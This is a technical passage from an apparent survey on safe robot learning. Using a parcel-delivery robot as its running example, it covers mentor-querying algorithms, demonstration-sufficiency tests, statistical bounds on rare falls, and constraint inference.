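The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each section has its own correct action, which can't be inferred from the correct actions in other sections. A wrong action carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges.

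Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions, and a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections. It has to guess there, so it typically takes about 450,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. These risks add up to 11.25, so the agent's chance of survival is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

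The number of sections has to be between the number of questions and the number of decisions. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of surviving. With fewer than 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about every one.

### When asking less and less is safe

The negative result depends on a mentor whose behaviour follows no learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of steps with a question can approach zero under these assumptions:

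- The mentor follows one fixed policy $\pi^m$, which belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows.
- The class is learnable in one of two senses. Either it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes that a worst-case sequence of situations can force on the best possible learner. Or it has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers, and the situations are not too concentrated. The latter means that no set of situations is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, for some fixed $\sigma>0$.
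- The mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. For some constant $L$ and all situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

- The agent can measure how far it is from earlier situations in which it asked.
- The mentor answers whenever the agent asks, before it has to act.

The agent doesn't need to know $L$, and it never observes how risky its actions were.

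The learnability condition has two versions because even simple rules can fail the stricter one. Suppose the mentor stops whenever a ledge is closer than some distance, and the agent doesn't know that distance. In a worst-case sequence, the next ledge can always fall between the longest distance at which the mentor is known to stop and the shortest at which they are known to go on. This can force mistakes forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. However, the VC dimension is only 1, and the agent can learn the rule if the ledges' distances are reasonably spread out.

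The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and uses these weights to choose which candidate proposes the next action. At random moments, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that would have answered differently. Before carrying out a proposed action, it also looks for the nearest situation in which the mentor gave that action. If none is close enough to the current situation, it asks the mentor what to do.

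The weighting keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the harm from each one, because an action that was right for the mentor in a nearby situation can't be much worse in the current one. The algorithm sets its distance threshold so that the number of mistakes multiplied by the harm from each one approaches zero.

### Actions with lasting effects

This guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who faces the same situations. If the robot has trapped itself in a cellar, it compares the robot with a mentor trapped in the same cellar, who couldn't do any better.

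Plaut and colleagues remove this loophole in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent and the mentor start from the same state and each act without resets, and the regret is the difference between their total rewards. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that takes the wrong first step now loses the reward of every later step. The mentor's action for one state must also lead to nearly the same distribution over next states when the agent takes it in a nearby state.

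The proof splits the lost reward into two parts. One comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches, and the other comes from reaching worse states than the mentor would. The proof can treat the "risk" at each step as the chance of being diverted to other states, so an algorithm with a small total regret in the catastrophe problem also keeps its states close to the mentor's. The lost reward is then at most $T+1$ times the catastrophe regret. If the catastrophe regret approaches zero, the average reward lost per step does too.

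These guarantees require very many questions. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bounds on the share of steps where the agent asks a question and on the catastrophe regret both shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithms. The table shows this factor without the constants.

| Numbers describing a situation | Factor after a million steps | Steps until the factor is 1% |
|---|---|---|
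| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

At ten steps per second, $10^{12}$ steps take over 3,000 years. These are worst-case bounds, and a real robot may do much better, but they give no useful guarantee for a robot that works from camera images. The bounds are this large because the agent has to cover an $n$-dimensional space with questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recorded demonstrations could make many of these questions unnecessary, since their agent starts without any demonstrations. With the 20 walks on file, for instance, the parcel robot might never need to ask about the main corridor. Plaut and colleagues leave the proof to future work.

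Their algorithm also does not use rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers. If the mentor never cuts through the workshop, nothing in the algorithm leads the robot to discover the shortcut.

### Doing better than the mentor

Kosoy's (2019) *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that can improve on its mentor, called the advisor. At each step, the agent either acts or lets the advisor act. The advisor must never take an action that reduces what is attainable in the long run, which rules out entering a trap, and in every state must have at least a small probability $\epsilon$ of taking a best action.

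The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It samples one hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a stretch of steps, as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act and learns from what the advisor does.

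Suppose one careful employee in a hundred cuts through the workshop. The robot delegates to a demonstrator at the workshop door until it has discarded the hypotheses in which nobody would enter. It can then take the shortcut on every trip, although the people it learned from rarely did.

Kosoy proves that the lost reward, as a share of the maximum, shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The number of delegations grows only like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. But the factors multiplying these terms are large. Ignoring an unspecified constant factor, the bound on lost reward with ten hypotheses, four actions and $\epsilon=0.01$ is at least $124\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, which falls to 12% only when the agent plans about a trillion steps ahead. The analysis also requires a finite number of states, whereas Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many.

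### Leaving unprecedented events to the mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent also seeks reward, but it relies on pessimism for safety. It takes its models of the world in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

Suppose the robot has three models of the workshop. The floor is sound in two of them, which have probabilities of 60% and 30%, but has a pit in the third, which has a probability of 10%. With $\beta=0.85$, the robot keeps only the first two models and drives across. With $\beta=0.95$, it keeps all three and goes around.

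A pessimistic agent explores very little, so it sometimes hands control to the mentor. It samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and defers if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by a large enough margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the agent defers less and less often.

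Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any event in a chosen complexity class, a designer can set $\beta$ high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent will not cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designer doesn't need to be able to describe the event, so the result is useful in a building where nobody has listed the hazards.

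The guarantee covers harmless unprecedented events as well as harmful ones. Driving into the workshop for the first time is also unprecedented, and a pessimistic enough robot would leave it to the mentor. If the mentor once drives along the edge of the dock, the guarantee no longer covers that event. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, and the calculation is intractable in general.

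Cohen and colleagues apply the same pessimism to imitation. Their imitator, described alongside the KL penalty, asks for help when its hypotheses disagree. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control the whole time, its probability with the imitator in control is also limited. The imitator starts with no knowledge, and neither it nor the environment is ever reset. However, it can't learn to do better than the demonstrator. Kosoy's agent can learn to use the workshop shortcut on every trip, while an imitator of the same people would use it about 1% of the time.

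In a small simulation with simple hypotheses, the imitator needed to ask few questions. It chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, and a client would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 possible demonstrators. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Clients made requests in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of requests. But it had only three clients to learn about, and a new building contains many more kinds of situation.

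### A mentor who answers in time

In these formal models, the mentor responds within a single time step. The parcel robot takes ten steps per second, but a person needs at least several seconds to look at a camera image and think, so the robot has to stop and wait for the answer. When loaded and driving at 1.5 metres per second, it needs almost 1.9 metres to stop, so it has to recognise an unfamiliar stretch of floor about two metres ahead. Where waiting isn't safe, as on a sagging plank, it still needs a fallback policy.

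The mentor's time is limited too. Suppose a hundred robots each make 50 deliveries a day and ask one question per ten deliveries. If each answer takes a minute, one person would need more than eight hours a day to answer all 500 questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and they would like to find ways for an agent to learn caution from bad but survivable experiences instead.

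A third condition is that the mentor's choices are safe. Plaut and colleagues measure regret relative to the mentor, so a mentor who falls once in 1,000 walks could produce a robot that does the same. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. A bad advisor is a bigger risk for Kosoy's agent, because it treats any action the advisor might take as safe. If an advisor sometimes crosses a weak floor, the robot may learn to cross it on every trip.

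A safe mentor also needs to know the building. Someone in an office who sees only the robot's camera image can't warn the robot about an unmarked pit unless they already know it's there. A long-serving employee would therefore be a better mentor than a first-time visitor, just as they would be better at judging ReQueST's imagined episodes.

### Recognising when to ask

The problem of the two identical corridors returns when the employee knows something the robot can't observe. In the lobby of one building, the robot asks which way to go, and the employee, who knows where the trap is, answers "left". The next building's lobby looks exactly the same, so the distance to the earlier question is zero and the robot doesn't ask. It goes left and enters the trap half the time. A robot using Parenting's count of earlier questions would eventually make the same mistake. Plaut and colleagues exclude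 this case by assuming that the agent fully observes its situation. Including the building's address in the robot's state would fix this example, but only because we know that the address matters.

Sharp edges are difficult even for a robot that observes everything. Suppose the robot describes its situation by its position alone, and its chance of surviving a step forward drops from 1 to 0 over 10 centimetres. Then $L$ is at least 10 per metre. To use this bound to guarantee that acting without asking carries a risk below one in a million, the robot would need an earlier answer from a position within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre of its current one.

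Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the situation would avoid this. In their example, the cancer risk of a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 millimetres, so a good description would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as very different. The agent doesn't need to construct this description, as long as it can tell how far the current situation is from earlier ones. But a distance measure that separates sound floor from rotten floor already contains much of the information the robot needed from the mentor.

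Their algorithm needs these distances to be exact, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They describe building such a detector as a major open problem. An imperfect detector can mistake familiar places for new ones, so that the robot asks the mentor needless questions, or mistake a new place for a familiar one, so that the robot drives on without asking.

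## How many demonstrations are enough

A designer with 20 recorded walks has to decide whether to let the parcel robot start work or to record more. The answer depends on what the demonstrations are for:

- **Performing the task:** can the robot carry a parcel to the lift?
- **Covering the situations it will meet:** do the recordings contain anything like the basement in poor light with a heavy load?
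- **Supporting a claim about rare harm:** do they justify saying that a fall happens less than once in 10,000 walks?

Twenty walks may be plenty for getting to the lift and still be far too few for the other two purposes.

### Enough to perform the task

Some tasks need only a few demonstrations. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025), a study of imitation learning on simulated manipulation tasks, used 1 to 5 demonstrations for a task with a door, 5 to 15 for a lifting task and 50 to 100 for two others. People recorded many of these demonstrations by steering the simulated robot with a 3D mouse.

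Designers usually find the right number by trial. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test that the robot can run after each demonstration. The robot doesn't know the demonstrator's reward, so it considers many rewards that could explain what it saw:

1. The robot gives each candidate reward $R$ a probability. A reward becomes more probable if the demonstrated actions would have been good choices under it.
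2. It draws a sample of rewards according to these probabilities, and finds the best policy for the most probable reward.
3. For each sampled reward, it compares this policy with the best possible policy and with random behaviour:

$$\text{regret}(R)=\frac{V_R^{\text{best}}-V_R^{\text{robot}}}{V_R^{\text{best}}-V_R^{\text{random}}},$$

where $V_R$ is the expected total reward under $R$.

4. It looks for a level that at least 95% of the regrets stay below. If that level is under the designer's threshold, the robot has enough demonstrations. Otherwise it asks for another.

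The robot has only a sample of rewards, so it sets the level in step 4 a little high. With 59 sampled rewards, it would have to use the largest regret it found, because even that has a $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%, chance of being too low.

In a simulated grid of 25 squares, the level came close to zero after five or six demonstrations, each showing only the best action in one square. Older worst-case bounds require 64,963 demonstrations to reach a regret threshold of 0.5 in such grids, and 3.65 million to reach 0.1. The new test needs far fewer because it assumes more, namely that the robot knows which features the reward depends on and has a model of how people choose actions.

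Trinh and colleagues also tried simpler stopping rules. One, which stops when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, was clearly less accurate. A run of similar demonstrations leaves the policy unchanged whether or not the policy is any good. After ten walks down the main corridor, an eleventh will probably leave the policy unchanged, but the robot will have learned nothing about the basement.

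Eleven people then tried the test in two simulated tasks. They had to demonstrate an action in 22% of the states in one task and 25% in the other, compared with 45% to 69% under the simpler rules, even though 8% to 14% of their demonstrations were not optimal. They also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators, who picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect people chose more informative examples.

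Low regret can still mean frequent harm. Suppose random behaviour always ends in a fall, the best policy never falls, and the trained robot either delivers its parcel or falls. The regret in the formula then equals the robot's chance of falling, however heavily the reward penalises a fall. A threshold of 0.1, the strictest that Trinh and colleagues tested, would allow a fall in one walk out of ten.

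### Enough to cover the building

Suppose six numbers describe the robot's situation: two for its position and one each for speed, heading, load and light. If the designer cuts each range into tenths, there are $10^6$ cells. The 20 walks contain 2,000 states, and each state lies in one cell, so the recordings touch at most

$$\frac{2{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.2\%$$

of the cells.

The true share is much lower, because consecutive states are so similar. In a building 50 metres long and wide, a cell covers five metres in each direction. A person who walks straight ahead at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in 100 steps and passes through about four cells, if nothing else changes. Twenty such walks reach about 80 cells, or 0.008% of the total. Even if the designer could draw states uniformly at random from the whole space, reaching 95% of the cells would take about 3 million draws.

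The robot will never enter most cells of the state space. To estimate roughly how well the demonstrations cover the states it is likely to reach, a designer can hold out each of the 20 walks in turn and measure the fraction of its states that are unlike any in the other 19. If the average is 5%, a robot that behaves like the demonstrators would meet about five unfamiliar states in a walk of 100. A robot that explores will meet more, because it goes where the demonstrators didn't.

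### Assumptions that reduce the need for data

Every method relies on assumptions that let one demonstration stand for many situations, instead of requiring a separate demonstration for each. Any of these assumptions can fail where there is a hazard.

*Smoothness* means that similar situations call for similar actions or carry similar risks. If each observation also holds for all neighbouring cells, it covers $3^6=729$ cells, including its own, and 2,000 well-spread states could in principle cover the whole space. The 80 cells from the walks would still cover at most 58,320, or about 6%. The robot would also treat the floor in the next five-metre cell as familiar, and at the loading dock that cell could include the drop.

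*Good features* reduce the number of dimensions. If danger depended only on speed and the distance to the nearest edge, there would be 100 cells instead of a million, and 20 varied walks might cover most of the cells that matter. As with CoCoRL, this approach fails if the features leave out a danger, such as a weak floor.

*Pretrained representations* come from networks that have already learned from large amounts of other data. Such a network may represent all stairwells similarly, so one demonstration at the top of a staircase could help at every other staircase, and the robot would need less data from this building. But the network may also represent two floors as nearly identical because they look alike, even though only one can support the robot's weight.

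With *known dynamics*, the robot doesn't have to learn how its actions change its situation. In the worst-case example for copying, this cut the number of demonstrations needed from five million to 500,000.

Knowing the form of a limit can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues used one trajectory when they knew the form and 50,000 transitions when they didn't. Their method for limits of known form also measures how nearly a trajectory satisfies the mathematical conditions for optimality under the inferred limit, and a poor fit can warn that the limit is inaccurate. Of their four simulated robots, the four-legged one had the least accurate limit, and its demonstrations also satisfied those conditions less well.

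### Enough to show that falls are rare

Suppose the demonstrators fall with probability $p$ on each walk, independently of the other walks. The chance that $n$ walks contain no fall is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

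The approximation works for large $n$, because $-\log 0.05$ is almost exactly 3.

| Walks without a fall | Highest compatible rate of falls per walk |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 29,956 | 0.010% |

Twenty walks without a fall are compatible with a fall rate as high as about one in seven. If the rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of sets of 20 walks would be free of falls. Laplace's rule gives a lower figure, 4.5%, because it estimates the rate instead of setting an upper limit on it.

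It takes about 30,000 walks without a fall to support the claim that the fall rate is below 1 in 10,000. That is twice as many recordings as Rahtz and colleagues' contractors made in 160 hours. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million walks without a fall. If a single fall occurs, the requirement for 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,000 walks.

The calculation assumes that the walks are independent. If all 20 people cross the same floor on the same morning, they have tested only one floor. For a claim about floors in other buildings, the sample size is then closer to $n=1$, for which the highest compatible rate is 95%. The designer must also count every walk, because deleting the recordings that end badly always leaves a clean record, whatever the true rate.

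### The demonstrator's record is not the robot's

The 13.9% figure applies only to the people who made the recordings. The robot that learns from them has a different body, makes its own copying errors and may explore where nobody walked. Thirty thousand safe walks by careful people would be good evidence that careful people rarely fall in that building, but a robot trained on those walks could still fall on its first trip.

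If the robot only copies the demonstrator, its chance of falling is at most the demonstrator's chance plus whatever the copying errors add. In the earlier example with a million candidate policies, the bound on that added chance drops to 1 in 10,000 with about 1.4 million demonstrations. The bound no longer applies once the robot starts exploring.

The direct way to support a claim about the robot is to count the robot's own episodes, but this has three problems. First, testing can itself cause the harm, since a robot that falls once in 1,000 walks will on average fall within the first 1,000 tests. Second, the robot has to be much safer than claimed. If its true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 29,956 walks without a fall. For a 90% chance, it needs a rate of about 1 in 280,000. Third, the count is valid only for a fixed policy. If the robot keeps learning,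 the designer has to restart the count after each update or prove that updates can't make the robot less safe.

In a simulator, 30,000 walks are harmless and may take only a few hours, but the result then holds only for the simulated building.

### Testing whether inferred limits are strict enough

For robots that infer their limits from demonstrations, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test that takes the amount of data into account. The designer chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and a total reward that the robot should be able to earn. With few demonstrations the method infers strict limits, and with more it can relax them. It works as follows:

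1. A neural network compares a possible trajectory with every demonstration. Each comparison adds a fraction of a count for "safe" and a fraction for "unsafe".
2. The program turns the two totals into a *beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Here the proportion can represent the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe.
3. It takes a cautious value from the low end of this distribution. At 90% confidence, the true proportion should be at least this high with probability 90%.
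4. As in Anwar and colleagues' method, training alternates between a policy, which here has to respect the cautious values, and the network.
5. If the finished policy earns less than the designer wanted, there are too few demonstrations. The designer collects more and runs the procedure again.

Suppose a route closely resembles $n$ demonstrations, each of which adds one full count for "safe". If the distribution starts out giving every proportion equal weight, the cautious value at confidence $\lambda$ is $(1-\lambda)^{1/(n+1)}$. At 95% confidence this is 37% for two demonstrations, 87% for 20 and 98.5% for 200. With 20 demonstrations, up to about 13% of people could still object, which is almost the same as the bound for 20 safe walks because the formulas are nearly identical. But in the method itself, a trained network sets how much each demonstration counts. If it wrongly treats the edge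 of the dock as similar to the corridor, it will count corridor walks as evidence that the edge is safe.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots with random disturbances and on two highway tasks based on recordings of human drivers. At 70% confidence, the violation rate during training fell below 30% for every simulated robot except the one balancing a pole, where all the comparison methods also struggled. They also gave a two-legged walker 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations at 80% confidence. The violation rate eventually fell below 20% in all three cases, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

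A cautious method should respond to a shortage of data in this way, by giving up reward instead of safety. But the researchers treat a violation rate below 30% as confirmation of 70% confidence, when confidence is actually the chance that the inferred limit is strict enough. If that limit is too loose, the robot might break the true limit in every episode or in hardly any. The researchers also state that the method can't guarantee a policy without violations.

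The method is hard to use in a real building because it also needs a known reward, demonstrators who never break a limit, and a simulator in which the policy can make mistakes. For the simulated robots, a program supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only the trajectories without violations. Such a set can't support the zero-failure bound, because it would contain no violations whatever the program's true violation rate was.

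*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) presents two algorithms for inferring constraints, with proven limits on the number of samples needed. Those samples come from exploring an environment, so a designer can't use the limits to determine how many people to record.

### Data used in published experiments

The table gives one headline figure for each method. A transition is a single step.

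| Method | Human or synthetic data | Quantity | Task | What was guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, Ross and colleagues | Human | About 15,000 labelled images | Racing game | Limited extra cost, if a person could correct each mistake |
| ReQueST, Rahtz and colleagues | Human | 15,000 recordings | Arena with a cliff edge | Nothing |
| Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues | Human | 2,541 hours | Minecraft | Nothing |
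| Sufficiency test, Trinh and colleagues | Human | Actions in 22% of states | Grid world | Low regret with 95% confidence, if the model of the demonstrator is right |
| SAVED, Thananjeyan and colleagues | Unclear | 100 demonstrations | Tying a surgical knot | Nothing |
| Learning model predictive control, Rosolia and Borrelli | Synthetic | 1 successful trip | Driving round an obstacle | No violations, if the model is exact and the constraints are known |
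| LS3, Wilcox and colleagues | Synthetic | 50 successes and 50 violations | Moving round an obstacle | Nothing |
| Optimistic forgetting, Quessy and colleagues | Synthetic | 25 demonstrations | Moving round a block | Nothing |
| CoCoRL, Lindner and colleagues | Synthetic | About 200 demonstrations | Crossroads | Limits respected, if the features are right and their averages exact |
| Confidence-aware inference, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues | Synthetic | 100 demonstrations | Two-legged walker | Limits intended to be strict enough with a chosen confidence |
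| Inference of a one-number limit, Zhang and colleagues | Synthetic | 1 trajectory | Four simulated robots | Nothing |
| Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues | Synthetic | 20,000 transitions | Picking out a block | Nothing |
| SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues | Synthetic | 2 million transitions | Navigation | Expected cost within budget in every episode, under strong assumptions |
| Parenting, Frye and Feige | Synthetic | 49 answers | Grid with water | Nothing |

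The methods that used the fewest demonstrations or answers, such as Rosolia and Borrelli's, assume a great deal. The amounts also aren't directly comparable, so Parenting's 49 answers about a small grid don't show that it is more efficient than a method that learned from camera images.

### What to record next

More demonstrations don't always help. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes that a growing dataset can contain a lot of repetition, and even behaviour that makes the policy worse, although every demonstration completes the task. It therefore treats selection as a separate problem, in which the designer looks for a fixed number $k$ of demonstrations that would most improve the robot's performance if removed from the dataset or added from a new batch.

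If the demonstrations cover too few situations, the designer needs more diverse routes. People can start from different doors, carry different loads and walk at different times of day. Choosing these conditions systematically avoids recording half the demonstrations in the main corridor at noon.

A demonstration that passes close to a boundary shows where the limit lies. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* presents a program that chooses such demonstrations automatically. The program generates several possible boundaries that fit the data so far and finds the point on each where its estimate is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted route between them should touch the boundary there. With a simulated quadcopter, this method correctly classified 99.2% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared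 with 94.2% when the program chose starts and goals at random. With a simulated ground vehicle, the improvement was mainly near the edges of obstacles, where errors matter most.

A program computed the simulated demonstrations, and the learner had a model of how the machines moved. It also accepted some starting points and goals that it estimated had only a 55% chance of being safe, or only 30% in one type of search. That is harmless in a simulation, but it would be too risky to send a person to such a point. A designer could require a much higher probability of safety and accept a less precise boundary, or ask an employee to mark the boundary on a floor plan.

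Recoveries are the most useful addition for a robot with a fallback policy, while labelled violations are the most useful for a network that has to recognise danger. Violations can also locate a boundary quickly. If an edge lies somewhere within a five-metre stretch, testing the midpoint of the remaining stretch seven times narrows it down to about four centimetres, but the robot falls in any test beyond the edge. Such tests should be run in a simulator or on a padded copy of the floor, where the robot can learn what an edge looks like but not where the building's own edges are.

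Recordings chosen for their training value can't be used to estimate how often harm happens. If a designer stages 20 recoveries and three end in a fall, the 15% rate applies to the staged situations, not to ordinary deliveries. Even if none ended in a fall, that wouldn't show that ordinary deliveries are safe. A designer who wants to train the robot well and get an unbiased estimate of risk therefore needs one set of recordings chosen to fill gaps in the training and another drawn at random from the robot's ordinary work, with no failures removed.
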